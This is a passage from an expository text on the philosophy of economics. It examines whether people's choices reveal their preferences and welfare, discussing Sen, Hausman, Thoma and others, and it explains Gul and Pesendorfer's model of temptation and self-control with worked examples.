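2. Someone who answers a question falsely or carelessly usually does not.
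3. People take more care, and mislead others less, when errors cost them something.
4. So choices are usually better evidence of what people want than answers are.

The conclusion is only a comparison. It gives economists a reason to pay the subjects of their experiments, as the Dutch researchers did, but not to disregard what the subjects say. It also does not settle what a preference is or what governments should provide.

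The claim that costly choices reveal more than free talk has exceptions. Talk can be informative. Camerer cites experiments in which players could send each other free messages, and inexperienced players revealed more of the truth than theory predicts for self-interested players. Costly choices can also depend on things that seem to have little to do with what a person wants. Camerer cites a field study in which restaurant customers who had drunk any alcohol tipped about two percentage points more, for example 15 percent of the bill instead of 13. This is only a correlation, and people who drink with dinner may be more generous anyway. But if alcohol did raise the tips, we still couldn't tell from the payments whether customers wanted to give the larger or the smaller tip.

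Choices and statements are both more reliable when people have something to lose by getting them wrong, so choices are not always better evidence than words. A patient who tells a surgeon which knee hurts has every reason to get it right, while a shopper who picks one of two brands of table salt has hardly any reason to think. People can also have a strong reason to give a false answer. Bernheim imagines a gunman who will shoot a man unless he says he is extremely happy. The man will say so, and an economist who equated welfare with reported happiness would have to conclude that the threat did him good.

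An approach based on choices handles this case better. If the man picks A over B when left alone, but B over A at gunpoint, Bernheim concludes that he prefers A to B, and also prefers B and staying alive to A and being shot. The two choices don't conflict, because the threat is treated as part of the options. But this works only because the observer knows about the gun. If a husband had threatened his wife at home, a record of her purchases would not show it.

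### Respect for persons

Gul and Pesendorfer also defend judging people's welfare by their choices. In another passage quoted by Noahpinion, they call the welfare analysis of neuroeconomists "a form of social activism", since it advises a person to change her preferences or someone in authority to intervene on her behalf. They say standard welfare economics takes her preferences as given and evaluates institutions. As an example of what they oppose, Pesendorfer quotes a 2001 argument by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi that when people are inconsistent over time, a benevolent planner would want to intervene even if their behaviour harms nobody else.

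The moral argument against such intervention, which supports the authority claim, can be put like this:

1. Competent adults are entitled to run their own lives, so others should not overrule them about their own good.
2. Judging a person's welfare by anything except her choices means overruling her.
3. So those who make policy should judge her welfare by her choices.

Few people would reject premise 1 outright, though every society makes exceptions. Camerer notes that in most American states people can consent to sex at about 16, vote at 18 and drink at 21. He finds it hard to believe that adolescents can decide wisely about sex several years before they can decide wisely about drinking, and thinks behavioural economics could make such rules more coherent. He also denies that he and his colleagues are eager to regulate. There may be a case for less regulation if, for example, people can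 avoid their mistakes by buying advice.

Premise 2 is much weaker. Thoma (2020) accepts the anti-paternalist ideal but points out that it does not settle which of a person's attitudes make up her interests. Orthodox economists use a consistent ranking derived from her choices, but an equally committed anti-paternalist could use her calm, well-informed judgements. A passer-by who pulls the tourist back from the kerb goes against her choice to step out, but does what she would want. Camerer suggests a similar approach for policy, in which economists would identify a person's mistaken choices, preferably by using her other choices as evidence. He thinks the standard approach avoids the problem by assuming that choices never go against true preferences, like an ostrich burying its head in the sand to escape danger.

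Premise 1 also does not require anyone to agree that a person has decided well. An official can let a decision stand while disagreeing with it, as a nurse can when a patient refuses a sedative.

Pesendorfer also argues that the economist's notion of welfare is a definition, so evidence cannot disprove it. Smith rightly replies that choosing a standard for judging policies is a moral decision, whether the standard is choice or happiness. If "welfare" just means getting what one would choose, the man with high blood pressure gains welfare from every tin of salty soup. That definition would not help a health minister decide whether to require clearer labels, because she would still want to know whether the soup is bad for him.

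### Three grounds for deference

Bernheim is more careful and gives three reasons for letting choices guide policy: choices are good proxies for well-being, deferring to them makes for better government, and choice has moral weight in itself. Suppose a 30-year-old man turns down his employer's pension plan every year, and an official wonders whether to enrol him against his will. All three are reasons to leave him out, but what would change the official's mind depends on which one the official relies on.

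If choices are proxies for well-being, the man's refusals are evidence that he is better off without the plan. Bernheim thinks this evidence is strongest when a person chooses the same way every time and others could change his choice only by misleading, confusing or coercing him. He admits that this view rests largely on introspection, which is awkward for anyone who relies on choices because they distrust introspection. As proxies, choices support only a presumption about well-being, which better evidence can overturn. If the official learns that the man misread the form and thought the plan would cost him half his salary, his refusals are very weak evidence that he is better off without it.

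Inferring well-being from choices requires an assumption, even when the person makes no mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never show which situations make a person better off. Their first example is a deliberately absurd one, in which a woman would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option, but would rather eat cake than die whenever she has both options. She always chooses the cake. Offered a menu with only death or a menu with death and cake, she picks the second, because she can now avoid death and would be unhappy not to. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who simply wants to live.

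Nobody believes that such a woman exists, but we know this from common sense and not from observed choices. Economists usually rule her out by assuming that an option is equally good for someone whatever else was on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model drops that assumption, but Kőszegi and Rabin show that it needs another one. Suppose a woman would be happier without candy in the house but would feel like a weakling if she got rid of it herself. She always keeps the candy, so the model represents her as better off with it, although she would be happier if someone else took it away. Kőszegi and Rabin still don't conclude that economists should give up revealed preference. They think the assumptions are often reasonable, and that economists need to worry only when they have a specific reason to doubt them.

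The argument from better government is that people do better overall in a society that respects choices than in one where officials can second-guess them. Bernheim takes it from John Stuart Mill, who held that nobody may rightfully compel a person to do something because it would make him happier. The official should leave the man alone even if she is fairly sure that he is making a mistake, because other officials with the same power would use it badly. This gives a firmer rule than the proxy argument does, but it applies only to people with power over others, so the man's friends may still tell him that he is wrong. The argument could also fail for a particular kind of decision, for example if countries that enrolled everyone in pensions turned out to have happier old people and no ill effects. Bernheim acknowledges that testing it means comparing well-being between societies, though he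 thinks a rough comparison may be enough.

If choice has moral weight in itself, the man's refusal counts even when everyone agrees the plan would make him better off. Bernheim attributes this view to libertarian philosophers such as Robert Nozick, who treated self-determination as a fundamental right. This view gives the man's choice the strongest protection, because no discovery about his well-being can justify overruling it. But it gives no reason to think he is better off without a pension. It may also leave welfare economists with little to do. Nozick thought taxation was morally illegitimate and wanted a state that only protects people from coercion, and such a state would have no pension policy to evaluate.

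Bernheim therefore suggests a more moderate version for governments that do more than this. Officials should judge a policy's effect on people by what those people would have chosen for themselves. This standard is clear for a man who turns down the plan every time. But if he signs up when the form arrives in January and refuses when it arrives in December, officials need a further rule. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed one that follows only the choices that do not conflict.

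## How menus, duties and beliefs separate choice from preference

The man who joins the pension plan in January and refuses it in December seems to contradict himself. But people with a single settled view can also seem to contradict themselves, and consistent choices can mislead an observer about what people want. This happens because a person's choice can depend on what else is on the menu, what she thinks she ought to do, and what she believes about the options, as well as how much she likes each one.

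### The last apple

At a dinner party, the fruit basket reaches a guest with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but she takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last piece. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choice function therefore has these two entries:

C({nothing, apple 1}) = {nothing}

C({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = {apple 1}

These choices violate WARP. They also violate the contraction condition, since she picks apple 1 from the larger menu but not when apple 2 is gone. An economist who infers her preferences from these records must conclude that she ranks taking nothing both above and below taking the apple, even though she is not confused.

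Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The statements "the basket is empty" and "the basket is not empty" contradict each other whatever the speaker is trying to do. Acts assert nothing, so they can conflict only in light of the person's aims. Suppose a guest takes an apple from one basket but leaves the last apple in another. Leaving it would make no sense if she wanted as much fruit as possible, but both choices make sense if she wants fruit only when she can have it without being rude.

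A menu can also change someone's choice by giving him information. In a 1957 example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a waiter offers a customer steak or fish, and he orders fish. The waiter then remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve those dishes and that only good restaurants can cook a steak. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) distinguish this customer from the polite guest. The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which he could describe without mentioning the other dishes, whereas the guest cares about not taking the last apple, which can't be described without mentioning what else is in the basket.

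### Redescribing the options

An economist can reply that the options were badly described, because taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple when another remains. Hausman uses a breakfast example to show how ordinary this kind of redescription is. Someone who prefers bread to cereal when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there isn't, has not changed her mind, because bread with butter is a different breakfast from bread without it. With the apples redescribed, the guest has a consistent ranking: an apple when another remains, then nothing, then the last apple.

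Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this reply into a general method. When an option appears on two menus, the economist asks whether picking it from one differs from picking it from the other in any way that matters by the person's standards. If not, he counts it as one option. If so, he counts it as two, rebuilds the menus, and tests the choices again. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that the redescribed choices satisfy every consistency axiom that the original choices satisfied, and can also satisfy axioms that the original choices violated.

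If economists can redescribe options without limit, any choices will satisfy the axioms of revealed preference. A diner who tosses a coin before every meal might order soup from {soup, salad}, salad from {soup, salad, pasta}, and soup again when the kitchen adds a curry. An economist could treat each dish as a different option on each menu. No option would then appear on more than one menu, so the diner could not contradict himself whatever he ordered. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the axioms are then no longer interesting, because violating them is logically impossible. By Samuelson's own standard, an assumption that places no restrictions on the data is meaningless.

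Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed a stricter method, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss. It leaves the options as they are but removes from each menu whatever a social norm forbids. When the basket holds one apple, the guest's only remaining option is to take nothing, so an observer cannot learn from her choice whether she wants the apple. But the method assumes that people never break the norm. A guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though she would leave the last pear. The method cannot represent how she weighs good manners against her desire for the mango, because it removes the mango from her menu.

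Some standards that depend on the menu do not forbid anything. Luce and Raiffa also describe an arbitrator who considers how far each side falls short of the best result it could have had. Suppose he wants the shortfalls of a buyer and a seller to be as equal as possible. Settlement A is worth 60 to each of them, B is worth 50 to the buyer and 75 to the seller, C is worth 100 and 10, and D is worth 10 and 100. With all four available, he picks A, which leaves each side 40 short. If C becomes unavailable, the buyer's best result drops to 60, while the seller's stays at 100. A would now leave the buyer 0 short and the seller 40 short, while B would leave them 10 and 25 short, so he picks B. Switching from A to B violates the contraction condition, even though no rule forbids A.

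A better limit is to allow only distinctions the person cares about. This permits "the last apple" and excludes "the apple in the blue basket", unless the guest cares which basket an apple comes from. But to apply this limit, an observer has to know what she cares about, as Sen said. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this. They offer their method as a way to represent such choices and say it does not weaken Sen's argument.

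The observer could watch more of her choices to find out what she cares about. If manners explain why she left the apple, she should take the last one when she is alone in the kitchen. This would be good evidence, but it depends on a hypothesis about manners that he got from knowing how people behave at dinner parties. Without that knowledge, he would have no more reason to check whether she was alone than whether it was Tuesday, and he could explain any surprising result by drawing another distinction between the situations.

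The menu objection therefore refutes the strict form of the evidence claim. It weakens the definition claim less, because someone could still hold that a preference is a pattern in choices among properly described options. But they would have to explain what makes a description proper without relying on preferences in some other sense.

### Choosing from duty

A host who wants to please the guest can also misread her manners. If he noticed that she left the apple, he might mistakenly stop buying apples. In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), Sen gives a similar example of a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair but will not rush to take it herself. If the host gives her a hard chair next time because she chose one before, she will be less comfortable than she could have been. She chose the hard chair partly out of politeness,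 and she no longer has that reason to avoid the comfortable one when someone else assigns the chairs.

Manners are a mild case of a larger problem that Sen had already raised in *Rational Fools* (1977). As Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Sen's argument depends on distinguishing three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. By commitment he means choosing from obligation or principle. Economists who study temptation use the same word for restricting one's own menu, so this section uses "duty-based choice" for Sen's meaning.

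Sympathy and commitment can both lead someone to help others, but they affect her own welfare differently. In an example from Sen, quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), your concern is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. It is commitment if the knowledge does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

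Suppose two sisters each give £50 a month to a campaign against torture. The older sister feels ill when she reads about torture, and giving makes her feel better. The younger does not feel ill but thinks she ought to help. Their bank records are identical, and an economist would infer that each prefers giving £50 to keeping it. The economist might also infer that each is better off for giving. That may well be true of the older sister, but it is probably false of the younger, who could have spent the money on something she would enjoy. Sen writes that duty "drives a wedge" between what a person chooses and her own welfare.

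People who act from duty sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for them. This would be impossible if their choices settled what is better for them, so the authority claim does not hold for them.

The usual reply is that the younger sister must get something from giving, such as a clear conscience. She often does, but for the reply to hold in every case, a clear conscience must always be worth more to her than anything else she could have done with the £50. If the only evidence for this is that she gave the money, the economist has assumed the conclusion. The same reasoning implies that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends must have gained more than he lost. If the reply is instead a factual claim about people's feelings, it is true of only some donors.

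Duty and self-interest can also favour the same choice. A shopkeeper may give honest change because cheating is wrong, and also keep her customers by doing so. Sen allowed for such cases by looking at the person's reason for choosing. The shopkeeper is acting from duty if she would give honest change even when cheating was safe and profitable, but a record of her sales on ordinary days would not show whether she would.

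Hausman agrees that preference and welfare are different, but he thinks Sen describes economists' use of "preference" wrongly. According to Sen, economists sometimes use the word for what makes a person better off and sometimes for what she chooses. Hausman says their practice fits neither meaning. A voter named Abigail, for example, may prefer a Republican majority in the Senate while believing that a Democratic one would be better for her. Hausman treats a preference as a ranking by everything the person thinks relevant, including her moral principles. On this view, the younger sister does prefer to give the £50, even though giving it is not best for her, and her donation is good evidence of that preference.

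If preferring something means being better off with it, as in Sen's narrower use, her donation would be poor evidence of her preference. On either use, her choice does not settle what is good for her. It may still settle what others should do, as a patient's refusal of a sedative can. Duty-based choice therefore refutes the part of the authority claim that concerns welfare, but leaves open how far others must respect a person's decisions.

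An observer can also misjudge whom a person cares about when that person acts from duty. Sen made this point in 1973 with the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years, and if both confess, each serves 10. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 20. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so two suspects who care only about their own sentences will both confess and serve 10 years.

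Now suppose both prisoners follow a code against informing on a partner. They stay silent and serve 2 years each. Each may care only about his own sentence and follow the code because he was brought up to, but an observer who assumes that their choices reveal their preferences will conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. If each does care only about his own, both serve less time by following the code than they would if both acted on their preferences.

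### The poisoned glass

A choice can also suggest the wrong preference when the person is mistaken about the facts. A man at a party drinks a glass of gin instead of a glass of water, not knowing that the gin is poisoned. If the observer describes the options by what is in the glasses, the man has chosen poisoned gin over water, which suggests that he would rather die than drink water. Several other rankings would explain the same choice.

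| What he believes about the glasses | What he wants | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe gin on the left, water on the right | To drink gin rather than water, and to live | Drinks from the left |
| Water on the left, safe gin on the right | To drink water rather than gin, and to live | Drinks from the left |
| Poisoned gin on the left, water on the right | To die | Drinks from the left |

Hausman argues against revealed-preference theory that choices come from preferences and beliefs together, so an observer can infer what people want from their choices only by knowing what they believe. Similarly, if a man chooses the left glass and the observer knows that he wants to live, the observer can infer that he thinks the left glass is safe. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, concludes that an economist who wants to get rid of psychological concepts faces a circular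 problem, since behaviour reveals beliefs only to someone who knows the preferences, and preferences only to someone who knows the beliefs.

The problem remains when the man is unsure. Suppose safe gin is worth 10 to him, water 8 and death −10,000, and he thinks the chance that the gin is poisoned is p. If he maximises expected utility, he drinks the gin when

10(1 − p) − 10,000p ≥ 8,

which means that p is at most about 1 in 5,000. Another man who values death at only −100 would drink it at any risk up to 1 in 55. An observer who sees someone drink the gin therefore cannot tell whether he thinks poison is very unlikely or is less afraid of dying.

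False beliefs often have less dramatic effects. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes there because he prefers it. A prediction, based on these visits, that both would still choose Bella Napoli after learning that Vesuvio was open would be right about Vincent but wrong about Tony.

The best reply is that an observer needs to see more choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person's preferences among a rich enough set of bets, if they satisfy certain axioms, determine both how likely she thinks each event is and how much she values each prize. An observer could offer the man a choice between two bets, one that pays £100 if the left glass is poisoned and one that pays £100 if a die lands on six. If he takes the bet on the die, he apparently thinks the chance of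 poison is less than one in six.

But this inference assumes that £100 is worth the same to him whichever event happens. If the bets pay out after he has drunk from the glass, £100 won on poison would be of little use to him, so he may bet on the die even if he thinks poison is more likely. The observer also has to assume that the man understands the bets and trusts the observer to pay. Savage's method is better than guessing from a single drink, but it still needs assumptions about the man's mind that his bets do not establish.

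The belief argument therefore defeats the simplest form of the definition claim, that preferring the contents of the left glass to those of the right just means choosing the left glass. It also defeats the strict form of the evidence claim, because an observer also needs evidence of what the man believed. It is the clearest objection to the idea that a person's choice settles what is better for him, since the man would have put the glass down if he had known what was in it.

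### Outcomes nobody can choose

Hausman draws another argument from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Suppose Ann can take a taxi home or give Ben her car keys and go on a trip with him. Ben would then choose between the beach and the mountains. Ann likes the beach best, then going home, and the mountains least. She should give him the keys if she expects him to choose the beach, and take the taxi if she expects the mountains.

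To explain what Ann does, a game theorist needs to know how she ranks the beach and the mountains. But she never chooses between them, because that decision is Ben's. If a preference is only a pattern in the choices she faces, she has no preference between them, and the theorist cannot write down the game. Ben's preferences raise the same problem. If Ann takes the taxi because she expects him to choose the mountains, he never gets to choose, and her decision depends on a preference he does not reveal.

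Similarly, a voter in a large election chooses which candidate to vote for, but not who wins. According to Hausman, her preference about who wins explains her vote. If two new candidates stand next time, her old vote helps predict her new one only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers.

A defender of the definition claim can answer that Ann would choose the beach if the decision were hers. This is probably true, and the answer works for many games. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about a choice, and that economists need to explain what makes that prediction true. There are also outcomes that no one could put on Ann's menu. If she and Ben have quarrelled, she may want him to apologise of his own accord. She could demand an apology, but then it would not be the unprompted one she wants. Her preference for an unprompted apology might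 still explain why she waits by the phone.

### What a preference is, if it is not a choice

Most philosophers of economics conclude from these arguments that preferences are distinct from choices and help cause them. They must then explain what a preference is. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real features of people's minds. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists also cannot see directly but treat as more than summaries of instrument readings.

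They also compare economics with linguistics, where behaviourists once treated speech as noise with no ideas behind it. Linguists gave this up under the influence of Noam Chomsky, who argued that it is hard to explain how children learn language if they only respond to what they hear. Children learning to talk hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that random trial and error would produce, which suggests that something in their minds limits what they try.

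Dietrich and List's mentalism lets economists attribute beliefs and preferences to people without studying their brains. It relies on functionalism, which says that a mental state is defined by its role. Beliefs represent how things are, and preferences motivate action. An economist can therefore say that the man at the party wanted gin without knowing anything about his neurons. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics does not reduce to neuroscience, but deny that this makes economics mindless.

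Guala thinks functionalism makes the answer suspiciously easy. If anything that plays the right role counts as mental, even a robot or a plant could have states of mind. Behavioural economists who ask for more realistic psychology also want much more than a new name for preferences. He proposes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile thing tends to break when dropped. Wine glasses and biscuits are both fragile, but for different physical reasons. Likewise, people, animals and committees can have the same preference, with different causes in each.

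Guala applies this to preferences that run in a circle. Suppose three committee members vote on lunch. One ranks soup first, then salad, then pasta. Another ranks salad first, then pasta, then soup, and the third ranks pasta first, then soup, then salad. By two votes to one, the committee prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup. A single person might show the same pattern because she notices taste in one comparison and price in another. Psychology could explain her preferences but not the committee's, which come from how it counts votes. Hausman accepts this criticism and now says his mentalist account covers only human preferences.

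### Thoma's defence of revealed preference

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) tries to answer the belief argument without giving up the view that preferences are patterns in choices. She accepts a limited mentalism, in which beliefs matter only for describing the options. On Beck's account of the proposal, a description must fit what the person believes about their possible actions and the consequences. It must also include any feature they perceive if they would choose differently when they thought it was absent.

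Under Thoma's proposal, the man who thought the gin was safe chose "drinking safe gin" over "drinking water". The description leaves out the poison because he did not know about it. For the guest, the description includes the fact that the apple is the last one, because this changes what she does, but omits the colour of the basket, which has no effect. The proposal therefore also limits how options can be redescribed. It would not help with the diner who tosses a coin, unless some feature of the menu that he perceives affects what he orders.

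Hausman objects that, on Thoma's account, an observer can't see what people have chosen. Tony and Vincent go to the same restaurant but count as making different choices, because Tony believes that Vesuvio is closed. To describe Tony's options, the observer has to find out what he believes, and this takes assumptions about what he wants. Even if Tony says "I believe Vesuvio is closed", his words are evidence of his belief only if he wants to tell the truth. Thoma could reply that economists can leave others to work out people's beliefs. But economists would then rely on evidence other than choices, so her defence gives up the strict form of the evidence claim.

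Beck's main objection is that Thoma's second condition implicitly brings back information about what motivates people, which she wanted to leave out of her descriptions of options. He asks why the guest's choice changes when the apple is the last one but not when the basket is a different colour. The obvious answer is that the guest cares about taking the last apple and doesn't care about the basket's colour.

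This objection seems weaker than Beck suggests. An experimenter can discover that a feature matters by changing it and seeing what people do, without knowing why it matters. A defender of Thoma can say that this finding is a pattern in choices. She still has to know whether people noticed the change, which is a fact about their beliefs, but her account already allows for beliefs.

Thoma has another reason to doubt that the preferences economists attribute to people are states of mind. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her a consistent ranking, an economist has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and may need many more distinctions. But on the quiet day she probably thought only that she liked coffee, so the economist's ranking is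 much more detailed than anything she had in mind.

Hausman replies that economists always simplify. They need to distinguish days with meetings from days without them only when the difference affects their prediction. He also points out that a record of someone's choices is no more detailed than her thoughts. An observer who has recorded her drinks for months may still be surprised when she has tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat. And she can rank the options by everything she thinks relevant without thinking hard about them, even on a whim.

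Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees that simplifying is often justified, but she worries that the description that best predicts choices may not be the one that best fits people's minds. She thinks economists should first find the pattern in people's choices and then ask what mental states explain it. She expects the explanation usually to involve something simpler than a complete ranking, such as liking one feature of a product. This is sensible research advice, and a mentalist could follow it. It shows that economists can postpone questions about the mind, but it doesn't show that a preference is only a pattern of choices.

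### What explains a choice

The difference matters more when economists want to explain choices. Suppose a woman takes coffee instead of tea, and later picks a raffle ticket for coffee over an equally good ticket for tea. The natural explanation is that she prefers coffee. Someone who thinks that preferences are choices might say instead that the first choice explains the second. Beck tests this idea by imagining a change to the first choice alone. If a passer-by knocked her hand and she picked up the tea by accident, she would still want the coffee ticket, because her preference causes both choices and the accident doesn't change it.

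A behaviourist could avoid this problem by saying that her circumstances explain both choices. She takes coffee whenever she believes that coffee and tea are available and she has no meeting. This does explain her choices, and would often be enough for a café deciding how much coffee to buy. But it uses her beliefs, which brings it very close to Guala's view that a preference is a disposition that depends on beliefs. The two views still differ on whether economists should also say that something in her produces the pattern. Beck thinks they should, because otherwise they cannot explain why some evidence other than choices is useful.

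His example, which comes from Guala, is a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony and Vince both give nothing, Tony because he believes that nobody else will give and Vince because he hates Christmas fairs. Tony is sorry that the fair will not take place. If an organiser promised to return the money unless enough neighbours contributed, Tony would probably give and Vince would not. She could discover this by making the offer and waiting, but if she already knows that Tony is sorry about the fair, she has a good reason to ask him first.

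## Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation and self-control

A person's order may not show whether she was tempted by something else on the menu. Suppose two women order vegetables at the same restaurant every day. One has no interest in the hamburger, while the other craves it but resists. Their lunches are identical, but they might choose different restaurants, because the woman with the craving would be glad to eat somewhere that serves no meat. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, show how an economist can use such choices between restaurants to measure both what a person wants and how hard she finds it to resist something else.

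### From meals to menus

In the model, a person chooses a menu in the morning, for example by booking a restaurant, and chooses a dish from it at lunchtime. The model starts from her morning ranking of menus. If the only dishes are vegetables and a hamburger, she has three menus to rank: {vegetables}, {hamburger} and {vegetables, hamburger}. A menu with one dish leaves her nothing to decide at lunchtime, so her ranking of {vegetables} and {hamburger} shows which dish she would commit herself to eating.

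Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) assumes that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Gul and Pesendorfer allow an extra option to make a menu worse. A ≻ B means that a person strictly prefers menu A to menu B, and A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them. If she would rather commit to vegetables than to a hamburger, her ranking of a menu offering both shows what she expects to happen at lunchtime.

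| Her ranking in the morning | What it suggests about lunchtime |
|---|---|
| {vegetables} ∼ {vegetables, hamburger} ≻ {hamburger} | The hamburger does not tempt her |
| {vegetables} ≻ {vegetables, hamburger} ≻ {hamburger} | The hamburger tempts her, but she eats the vegetables |
| {vegetables} ≻ {vegetables, hamburger} ∼ {hamburger} | The hamburger tempts her, and she eats it |

Standard theory, which values a menu by its best dish, allows only the ranking in the top row. The other two rankings show a preference for commitment, meaning that the woman strictly prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. The middle ranking is more surprising, because having the hamburger on the menu makes her worse off even though she does not eat it.

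### What the axioms exclude

The options on a menu can be lotteries, such as an even chance of vegetables or a hamburger. A dish she is certain to get counts as a lottery with one prize. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the ranking of menus satisfies four axioms: ordering, continuity, independence and Set Betweenness.

Ordering requires the ranking of menus to be complete and transitive. This excludes someone who cannot say which of two restaurants she would rather book, and someone who prefers restaurant A to B, B to C, and C to A.

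Continuity means that a tiny change to a menu cannot greatly change how good it is. This rules out the preferences of a woman who easily resists hamburgers of 150 grams or less but always eats a larger one. Adding a 150-gram hamburger to a menu of vegetables does her no harm, but if the hamburger is a gram heavier, she eats it and regrets it.

Independence concerns chance. If A ≻ B, then for any third menu C and any probability α between 0 and 1,

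αA + (1 − α)C ≻ αB + (1 − α)C.

The menu αA + (1 − α)C contains every lottery that gives an option from A with probability α and an option from C otherwise. Suppose a woman prefers the meatless restaurant to the diner, and a coin toss will decide whether she eats at the place she picked or at her office canteen. The canteen is equally likely whichever she picks, so it gives her no reason to switch to the diner. The axiom also assumes that she doesn't mind whether the coin toss comes before or after she orders. This assumption is stronger for someone who struggles with temptation, since she may find it easier to order a salad for a lunch that might not happen.

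Independence also makes temptation proportional to probability. If resisting a hamburger lowers a woman's utility by 3 units, resisting an even chance of a hamburger or vegetables must lower it by 1.5. Someone who feels no temptation until the hamburger is certain violates the axiom.

Set Betweenness is the axiom that lets temptation in. If A is at least as good as B, then the combined menu A ∪ B must lie between them:

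A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive this by assuming that a dish she does not eat can never make her better off, and that only the most tempting dish on the menu can make her worse off. Suppose two restaurants merge their menus. The restaurant that already served the dish she picks from the merged menu was at least as good as the merged one, because she could have eaten the same dish there with no more temptation. The restaurant that already served the most tempting dish was no better than the merged one, because she faced the same temptation there with fewer dishes to choose from. So the merged restaurant can't be better than both originals or worse than both.

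The man who might win the lottery and buy a car violates this axiom because he values a menu with both options above either option alone. Someone whose temptations add up also violates it. She can cope with a hamburger or a pizza on the menu, but resisting both exhausts her, so a menu with both is worse for her than a menu with only one of them. Gul and Pesendorfer knew of such cases but excluded them to stay close to standard theory, so that any difference in behaviour would come from temptation alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this leaves out plausible forms of temptation.

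### The utility of a menu

Theorem 1 states that a ranking of menus satisfies the four axioms exactly when there are two continuous utility functions, u and v, such that the person ranks every menu A by

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Both functions are linear, which means that the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

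The function u is the commitment ranking. On a menu with a single dish x, the two v terms cancel and leave U({x}) = u(x), so u gives her ranking of dishes when each is the only one available. The function v is the temptation ranking, which measures how strongly each dish tempts her when it is on the menu.

To see what the formula means for a larger menu, let x be the dish with the highest u + v and y the dish with the highest v. Then

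U(A) = u(x) − [v(y) − v(x)].

She gets the commitment utility of the dish she eats, minus the difference in temptation between the most tempting dish and the one she eats. This difference, the cost of self-control, is zero when she eats the most tempting dish and positive otherwise.

### Two women and a hamburger

Amy and Beth have the same commitment ranking. If either had to commit to a lunch in the morning, vegetables would be worth 10 to her and a hamburger 4. They differ only in how much the hamburger tempts them.

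| | u | Amy's v | Amy's u + v | Beth's v | Beth's u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hamburger | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

Amy values a menu with only vegetables at 10 and a menu with only a hamburger at 4. At a restaurant that serves both, she eats the vegetables, because 10 is more than the hamburger's value plus its temptation, 4 + 3 = 7. Resisting the hamburger reduces the value of the meal by 3, so she values the mixed menu at 10 − 3 = 7.

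Beth eats the hamburger, because 12 is more than 10. She incurs no self-control cost, but her meal is worth only 4 by her commitment ranking. She values the same three menus at 10, 4 and 4.

Both women would book the meatless restaurant if it cost them nothing. Booking it changes what Beth eats and is worth 6 to her. It is worth 3 to Amy, even though she would have eaten vegetables anyway. Amy's case gives a test for self-control that uses only choices. According to Theorem 2, a person has self-control at a menu exactly when she strictly prefers some smaller menu from which she would make the same choice. Economists had often used "self-control" to mean commitment, but in this model a person commits in the morning, when she chooses the restaurant, and exercises self-control at lunchtime, when she chooses the meal.

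Amy's menu values alone do not prove that she resists temptation. In the lecture slides *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2022) describes someone who always gives in to temptation but feels it only half the time. If she values the vegetables-only menu at 10 and the hamburger-only menu at 4, as Amy does, then the mixed menu is worth an average of 7 to her, which is also its value to Amy. An observer who

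 sees what the two women eat, and not only how they value menus, can tell them apart, because Amy has vegetables every day and the other woman has them only about half the time.

### Recovering the two rankings from menu choices

Economists can't observe utilities, so they have to infer them from choices. Two of the values are set by convention, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Suppose an economist sets {vegetables} at 10 and {hamburger} at 4. To find the value of the mixed menu for Amy, he offers her another option in the morning. A coin toss will decide her lunch, with vegetables on heads and a hamburger on tails, and she will have no say afterwards. This is a menu with one lottery on it, so its value is the average of 10 and 4, which is 7. If Amy is indifferent between the coin toss and the mixed menu, the mixed menu is also worth 7 to her, and the cost of self-control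 is 10 − 7 = 3.

This method does not work for Beth. She values the mixed menu at 4 because she expects to eat the hamburger, and she would value it at 4 whether the hamburger's v was 8 or 800. The economist can still measure how much the hamburger tempts her, but he has to start with a dish she can resist.

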